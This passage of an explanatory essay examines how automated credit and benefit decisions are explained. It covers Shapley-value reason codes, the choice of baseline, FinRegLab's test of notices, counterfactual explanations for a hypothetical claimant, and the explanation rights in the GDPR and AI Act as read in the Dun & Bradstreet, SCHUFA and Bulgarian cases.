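This division is fair to the two factors, but it hides how the model works. Another model might deduct 20 points for a recent job change and 20 for a recent loan, whether or not they occur together. The Shapley values would again be 20 and 20, so the two lenders would send identical notices. If the applicant is 30 points short of the pass mark, though, the right advice differs:

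| | Shapley values | Points regained once the job change is no longer recent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the combination costs points | 20 and 20 | 40 | Approval |
| Each factor costs points by itself | 20 and 20 | 20 | Refusal |

Both notices satisfy the commentary, which doesn't require a lender to explain how a factor affected the decision. The applicant who could get the loan just by waiting a few months wouldn't learn this from the notice.

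### Why the baseline matters

As in the earlier fraud check example, the result depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Lenders usually average over a reference group. Suppose half of the group has neither a recent loan nor a job change, and the other half has a recent loan but no job change. The job change accounts for 20 of the 40 points compared with the first half and all 40 compared with the second, so on average it receives 30 points and the loan 10.

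Some standard software compares applicants by default with a random sample of the data used to develop the model. According to FinRegLab, many lenders use approved applicants instead, because the notice is supposed to explain a refusal. Others use all applicants. Nair and colleagues report that a common choice is an imaginary applicant with the best or nearly the best value on every factor, and suggest that a more typical value, such as the median, would be more reasonable.

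Another possible baseline is the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan. It is the most favourable to applicants because it identifies the smallest change that would be enough for approval. But it differs for every applicant, which makes it harder to explain, and the line between approval and refusal is itself an estimate.

A readable model solves only part of this problem. If each factor adds or subtracts its own points regardless of the others, there is no joint effect to divide among them. But the three-factor scorecard worked this way, and its principal reasons still changed with the baseline.

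### From model inputs to a letter

Complex models often use many inputs that record versions of the same fact, so lenders group these inputs before choosing which reasons to give the applicant. In an example from FinRegLab, the four largest Shapley values for a refused applicant all concern late payments on bank or retail cards, over 30 or 90 days, so without grouping the applicant would receive four versions of one reason.

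| Reason after grouping | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Too many recent late payments on credit cards | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.7 |
| Too much of the available credit in use | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Unsecured balances too high | 0.1 |
| Recent bankruptcy | 0.1 |

The grouped list is more informative, but grouping also lets a lender choose which factors the applicant sees. A label such as "financial stability" could combine someone's profession with their income and savings, and the applicant would not learn that their profession counted. FinRegLab acknowledges that irresponsible grouping can obscure how the model works.

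The wording of a stated reason can also introduce errors. Some models treat both very low and very high use of available credit as risky. A lender that automatically prints "credit usage too high" would misinform an applicant who had hardly used any. "Credit usage" would be accurate and lawful, but the applicant would not learn from it whether to use more credit or less.

### What tests have found

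Some methods don't identify the right factors. One early approach was to train a simpler model to imitate the complex one and then explain the simpler model. FinRegLab now advises lenders not to use this approach for notices because it can't accurately measure how much each factor mattered in the original model. This agrees with Rudin's objection to simplified explanations. In an earlier study with Stanford economists, FinRegLab found that only some tools reliably identified the factors that were important to a model's predictions for individual applicants. Many tools based on Shapley values did well, but not all, so a lender can't assume its notices are accurate just because it uses a well-known method.

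The calculation mixes two people's data. If it combines one applicant's large total debt with another's tiny monthly repayments, the model has to score someone who probably doesn't exist. Nair and colleagues warn that the model may be unreliable on such cases, and suggest treating closely related factors as one. Exact calculation is also slow. With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations to score, so software often uses a sample, and the results are unstable if the sample is too small.

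FinRegLab describes a test that lenders can run on their own notices:

1. Take a refused applicant and one of the stated reasons.
2. Replace all the data behind that reason with the data of a randomly chosen strong applicant.
3. Score the application again, and check that the score improves and that the reason moves down the list.
4. Repeat this with other strong applicants and average the improvement.
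5. Do the same for reasons that did not make the list, and check that they produce smaller improvements.

This test would expose the hidden combination of the job change and the loan in the example. Removing the job change would improve the score by 40 points, twice its Shapley value, and the loan's Shapley value would fall to zero even though the loan hadn't changed. FinRegLab accepts that the test doesn't establish the true reasons with certainty, since related factors may carry the same information. The result is still much better evidence than the notice alone, because it comes from the model's behaviour.

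Applicants can't run this test without access to the model, but they can use a notice to find mistakes in their data, such as a default on a student loan they never had. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them a loan, and to let them correct errors. Applicants will then be able to check every input, but will still depend on the lender to tell them which inputs mattered most.

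## What European law requires an affected person to be told

In the European Union, someone refused by a fully automated decision can ask how the system used their data, and the explanation must help them contest the decision. In the United States, a lender can tell an applicant that "length of residence" counted against her without saying how.

The right to be told comes from two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful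 information about the logic involved". Academics argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had scored her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. When the data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic, it challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed that her credit standing was very good.

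An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that CK had been told enough, although the company had added nothing. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what she should receive. The expert listed

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex,
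- the mathematical formula for the score,
- the value she received for each factor, and
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court feared that without such a check any company could supply false information. It already had reason to suspect this because a person with very good credit standing had been refused a contract for 10 euros a month.

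The Court of Justice held that people can require the controller, the organisation responsible for processing their data, to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", but it did not adopt the expert's list. The explanation has to be concise, intelligible and easy to access. The controller can't satisfy this duty by handing over an algorithm or describing every step, but it must explain even a complex system. For a credit profile like CK's, the national court could decide that it is enough for the controller to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

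The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. If the phone company's refusal relied on a different calculation from the one Dun & Bradstreet described to CK, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the one actually used. An organisation that simply forwards a language model's written reasoning takes a legal risk, because that text often omits things that influenced the output. A short rule trace would be safer. A mechanistic explanation could be faithful too, but few affected people would understand it.

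But the Court gave CK no clear right to test the explanation herself. It said her right to check the personal data comes from another part of Article 15, and it did not order the company to show her other people's scores. CK could tell something was wrong because very good credit standing was inconsistent with a refusal. A false explanation that was consistent with the refusal would have been much harder to detect.

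### Who gets to see a trade secret

A controller can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method a trade secret. If it believes the explanation would reveal a secret or other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

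This procedure could partly solve the Vienna court's problem. A judge who has the formula and the comparison scores can appoint an expert to recalculate CK's score, even if CK receives only a short explanation. But someone has to pay for the expert, and most people who are refused a phone contract won't pursue the case that far.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered trade secrets in four cases against SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, on 21 October 2026. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that if SCHUFA's score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with a person, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. These types include past defaults, recent credit applications and length of credit history. SCHUFA can't refuse by making a general claim that disclosing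 the weighting would reveal a protected algorithm.

The claimants haven't received that explanation yet. SCHUFA formally won all four appeals, so a court in Dresden must rehear the cases. The claimants must also rewrite two parts of their requests that the judges found too vague. In 2023, SCHUFA had already sent them a risk rating for each type of data, so the weighting may be the main thing they gain.

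### When a score counts as a decision

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly on" the score, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* summarises the test. Without this rule, the credit bureau could argue that the bank makes the decision, the bank could reply that it doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score, and the applicant would have nobody to ask.

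The same reasoning could apply to Ms A. If officials almost always sign what the assistant recommends, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision despite the signature. If an official works out Ms A's countable savings from the file, the official isn't relying strongly on the assistant, and Ms A would need another right, such as the right to be given reasons by a public body. The share of recommendations that officials reject is only weak evidence either way, because careful officials would also rarely reject the advice of an accurate assistant. The time officials spend on each file would be better evidence, as it was in the Australian visa case.

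Courts are still deciding when the right applies. The German judges questioned whether it covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. An Austrian consumer association has sued an online shop that automatically withholds options such as payment by instalments because of a credit rating. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that the Court of Justice has to decide whether withholding these options is an automated decision.

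In September, Janal (2026) complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that German civil courts had mostly carried on as before despite the EU rulings. The October judgments partly support her, since they name six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

The threshold is lower for consumer credit. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for human intervention, a clear explanation and a review of the decision whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data.

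In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would make automated decisions easier to justify. The proposal would also let controllers reject requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. This could affect people who want an explanation for use in a lawsuit.

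### A counterfactual explanation for Ms A

Computer scientists use the term "counterfactual explanation" for a statement of how different data would have changed the result. Suppose the assistant compared Ms A's full 18,000 euros with the limit and never considered the exception. The public body could write to her: "If your savings had been 2,000 euros lower, the system would have recommended the grant."

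This explanation has advantages. It is short, and Ms A can understand it without knowing anything about language models. It reveals little about how the supplier built the system. Anyone who can run the assistant can test the explanation by changing one number in the file. The Court's example suggests that a national court could accept it.

But it could easily mislead Ms A into thinking she has too much money. She might spend 2,000 euros and apply again instead of contesting a refusal that was wrong.

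| Change to the file | The assistant recommends | The rules require |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refusal | Grant |
| Savings of 16,000 euros instead of 18,000 | Grant | Grant |
| Compensation received 14 months before the claim instead of 8 | Refusal | Refusal |

The last row would help her most. Under the rules, the age of the payment decides the claim, yet changing it did not change the assistant's output. A counterfactual explanation normally reports changes that would have altered the result, so it would leave this one out. The body could avoid this omission by testing every fact that the rules make relevant and also reporting those that had no effect.

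With a statistical score, many different changes may each have led to approval, and the company chooses which to report, as it can with feature attribution. Suppose a lender would have accepted a rejected applicant if she had earned 3,000 euros more a year, or if she had lived in a different district on the same income. Knowing about the income change is more useful if she wants to apply again, while knowing about the district is more useful if she suspects discrimination, even though it would be unreasonable to move house to get a loan.

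### Can people use what they are told?

Critics doubt that the ruling helps people contest decisions. SmarterArticles describes a legal scholar in Poland who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three researchers in Germany who argue that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. In Ms A's case, for example, someone can calculate the counterfactual from the model and her file without reading the regulation, so the result would be the same if the refusal were correct. People have a right to an explanation, but it may contain nothing that would help them win an appeal.

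The GDPR also doesn't define what makes a credit decision wrong. CK could have an outdated address corrected or object to an unlawful factor. But if the data was right and the factors were lawful, the company could probably still refuse her the phone contract, even if she fully understood her score.

In the ruling's defence, people can't contest a decision with information they can't use. The Court reasoned from Article 22(3) that a person needs an intelligible account of the reasons to exercise the rights to express a view and contest the result. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge errors or discrimination if they don't know why a system decided as it did. The expert's formula would have been of little use to CK without an expert to read it. Babic and colleagues would go further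 and say she needs good reasons for the decision, whatever the computation was.

The defence is convincing about what belongs in a letter to CK, but it doesn't answer the whole criticism. To use a reason, a person also needs something to compare it with. In benefit cases the law provides this, so a public body that wants to give Ms A a fair chance should send her the savings rule and its exceptions along with the counterfactual. No such rule exists for a credit score, so someone who doubts the score has to rely on the error rate for similar people or on an authority that inspects the model.

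### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). The deployer, which is the organisation using the system, owes it to anyone affected by a decision if

- the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure,
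- the decision has legal effects or similarly significant ones, and
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III includes systems for recruitment, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and eligibility for public benefits. The deployer must explain clearly what part the system played in the decision and set out the decision's "main elements".

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
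|---|---|---|---|
| When the right applies | The decision is solely automated | The credit assessment involves automated processing | The decision relies on a listed high-risk system |
| Who has to explain | The controller, which may be a credit bureau | The lender | The deployer |
| What they have to explain | How the system used the person's data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

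Ms A can use Article 86 even if an official made the final decision. The public body might reply: "The assistant read your file and recommended refusal. The official compared your savings with the limit, agreed, and did not separately consider your compensation." This reply would tell Ms A what to contest. It doesn't describe the model's computation, but the article doesn't clearly require that. The body would need the run log and the official's notes to write the reply, and the main elements of the decision could come from a rule trace or a cited rule that the official had actually applied.

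Article 86 may not apply to the system that is easiest to explain. Suppose a language model only extracts facts from Ms A's documents and a program applies the savings rules. The Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and Article 6 exempts some tools that do only preparatory work, so a supplier could argue that neither part is a high-risk AI system. Ms A might then have to rely on the GDPR or national law to get a trace that the program could easily produce.

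Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. When a decision falls under both the GDPR and the AI Act, a court may have to decide how much Article 86 adds.

### Does Article 86 already apply?

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for systems that serve as safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Sofia Globe's *European Parliament approves AI Act amendments, 'nudifier' ban* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the change to allow time for standards and support measures.

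The postponed sections are in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and has no starting date of its own, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

A deployer's one serious counterargument is that Article 6, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, is also in Chapter III. If the postponement covers Article 6, then arguably no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. The better reply is that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too when they rewrote the timetable. But a court could reasonably prefer the deployer's reading.

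Even if Article 86 applies now, deployers will go 16 months without much of the support the Act is meant to give them. Until December 2027, suppliers of listed systems don't have to build in automatic logs or give deployers the information they need to interpret the output. The Act also doesn't yet require deployers to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision, so people may not know they have something to ask about.

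### Two cases from Bulgaria

The Sofia District Court has asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 in two cases. In one, a phone company called Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that software that automatically calculates fees falls under Article 86, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025).

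The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, including whether a court can demand the source code, the algorithm and the "black box data". Another is whether a consumer may have to pay part of the legal costs if the company explained its calculation only after suing.

Phone bills don't obviously belong to any category in Annex III, and software that multiplies a fee by a number of months may not be AI. A rule trace would also settle most of the factual dispute without any source code. Several of the questions are about whether compensation for ending a contract early should use the standard monthly fee or the lower promotional one. If the standard fee is 25 euros, the promotional fee is 15 euros and the company charges for three months, the total is either 75 or 45 euros. A customer can't easily tell from "compensation: 75 euros"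 which fee the company used, but can from "3 × 25 euros". The judge would still have to decide whether the company was allowed to use that fee.

The Sofia court later sent a second request in the same dispute. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that the Court of Justice rejected the request in December 2025 because it gave too little information about why an answer was needed.

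The second case, DZI (C-245/25), is between two insurers. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), a court expert used software that simulates a road accident from data he enters. The developer didn't intend the software for the EU market, so the expert adapted it to European standards and checked its results against his own knowledge. The Sofia court asks whether this kind of check satisfies the right to an explanation, and whether the expert has to fully explain the algorithm, including elementary calculations.

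A great deal depends on what checking involves. Suppose the software reports that a car which skidded 20 metres was travelling at about 60 km/h, and the speed limit was 50. That is a believable speed, and an experienced expert might approve it. A simple formula gives the speed in metres per second:

speed = √(2 × friction × 9.8 × length of the skid)

With a friction value of 0.7, typical of a dry road, the result is 16.6 metres per second, or about 60 km/h. With a value of 0.4 for a wet road, it is 12.5 metres per second, or about 45 km/h. An expert who redid the calculation would have to choose a friction value and would probably notice that the software had assumed a dry road, but one who only asked whether 60 km/h seemed reasonable could easily miss that assumption.

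| Possible answer from the Court | Form of justification it would favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's professional approval is enough | The expert's own written reasons | A believable error may pass |
| The expert has to recalculate or test the result and show how | A direct check of the output | Some results are too complex to recalculate |
| The expert has to account for every calculation | A rule trace | It would exclude most language models and much commercial software |
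| The court can demand the code and data | Provenance records, and tests by another expert | Someone has to protect trade secrets and pay for the tests |
| Article 86 doesn't cover the software | Whatever national rules on evidence accept | Protection varies between countries |

An AI system that an expert uses in a court case may fall outside Annex III, which covers systems that a judicial authority uses, or that others use on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law. EU Law Radar points out that an expert is not a judicial authority, though the risk of error doesn't depend on who runs the software. It suggests borrowing the test from *SCHUFA Holding* and asking whether the court draws strongly on the output, in which case the expert's signature would prove very little.

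EU Law Radar also says that requiring a full account would probably make proprietary software practically unusable in court, because no supplier would disclose one. If the Court requires less, how much anyone explains could depend on the software licence. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a supplier could disclose the method to the judge but not to the other insurer, which would avoid both problems. If the expert had to show a recalculation, the supplier would often not need to disclose anything.

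Timing could prevent the Court from answering any of this. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) described both cases as undecided in May 2026 and stated that neither could succeed on Article 86 yet. EU Law Radar lists DZI as pending. The last two questions in DZI are whether a national court can ask about rules that don't apply yet, and whether the Act covers relationships that began before it applied but still have legal effects. If the Court answers no to both, a later case will have to establish how much human checking is enough.
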